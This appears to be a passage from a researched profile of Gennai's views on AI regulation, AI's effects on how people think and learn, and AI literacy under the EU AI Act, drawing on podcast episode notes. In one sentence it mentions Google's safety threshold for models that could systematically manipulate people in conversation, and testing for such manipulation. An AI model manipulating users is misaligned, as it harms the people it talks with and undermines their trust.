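Most of the evidence for Gennai's recent views on regulation comes from podcast episode notes. In April 2026 she appeared on *Product Rising*, Women In Product's podcast for product managers. According to the episode note, she argued that the world is making progress on AI rules and regulations. The note also lists discussions of "rules versus principles" and of how a US federal law "could solve some problems", but not which approach she prefers or what the law should contain.

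A rule specifies in advance what a company may not do, which makes violations easier to prove, but it can become outdated as the technology changes. A principle such as "avoid unfair bias" lasts longer and covers cases nobody foresaw, but its effect depends on who interprets it. Google's 2018 AI Principles contained both, and in 2025 the company removed the part that most resembled rules. A federal law could spare companies from following different requirements in each state, but it would protect the public better only if its requirements were at least as strict as those of the state laws it replaced.

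It is hard to tell whether Gennai has changed her mind about regulation since leaving Google. According to the note to EqualAI's *How to Manage the Creation of Responsible AI Products for Billions*, she discussed how AI "should or should not be regulated" on an earlier podcast, but the note does not include her answer. Google's official advice to governments at the time was to build on existing regulation sector by sector, match requirements to risk and make standards compatible across countries. Gennai may not have agreed with all of this, and a federal law could also follow this approach. While at Google, she focused her public remarks on what companies should do themselves.

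Gennai reportedly thinks regulation is progressing. Stanford HAI describes the spread of government-backed AI safety and security institutes to more countries, which supports her view only weakly, because a country can set up an institute to test models without placing any legal duty on the companies that make them.

### Effects on people and AI literacy

According to the note for Women In Product's episode, Gennai thinks the world may be moving too slowly on AI's effects on people, especially on how they think, learn and communicate. The note describes her work as training leaders to gain from AI "without eroding human capacities". It also mentions a discussion of AI's "harm categories", without naming them, and lists four skills for the future: resilience, analytics, communication and creative problem-solving. It suggests that companies should perhaps not call themselves "AI-first".

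Large developers pay some attention to these effects. Google added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically manipulate people in conversation. It also reported research on people's relationships with AI and on users' mental wellbeing, and funded academic work on how AI affects teenagers and early childhood development. But in 2026, members of the DeepMind team that studied the psychological effects of chatbots feared for their research.

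It is unclear whether this attention is enough, and some effects are hard to study before a launch. Testers can find out in a few weeks whether a chatbot manipulates people, but if employees gradually lose the ability to write or analyse without help, the loss may take years to appear. It will also depend more on how they use the tool than on what the model can do. A review just before release, like those Gennai ran at Google, is unlikely to catch it.

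Her answer appears to be training. AI literacy was a topic of her 2025 interview on Leading Transformational Change, and the 2026 episode had a section on why companies should focus more on training programmes. EU law gave employers a reason to follow this advice, as the AI Act's literacy obligation took effect in February 2025, according to the Ropes & Gray law firm's podcast *Navigating AI Literacy* (2025). The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

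That definition is narrower than the concern the Product Rising note attributes to Gennai. An employee could learn to spot a chatbot's errors and protect customers' data but still get worse at writing a report without the chatbot.
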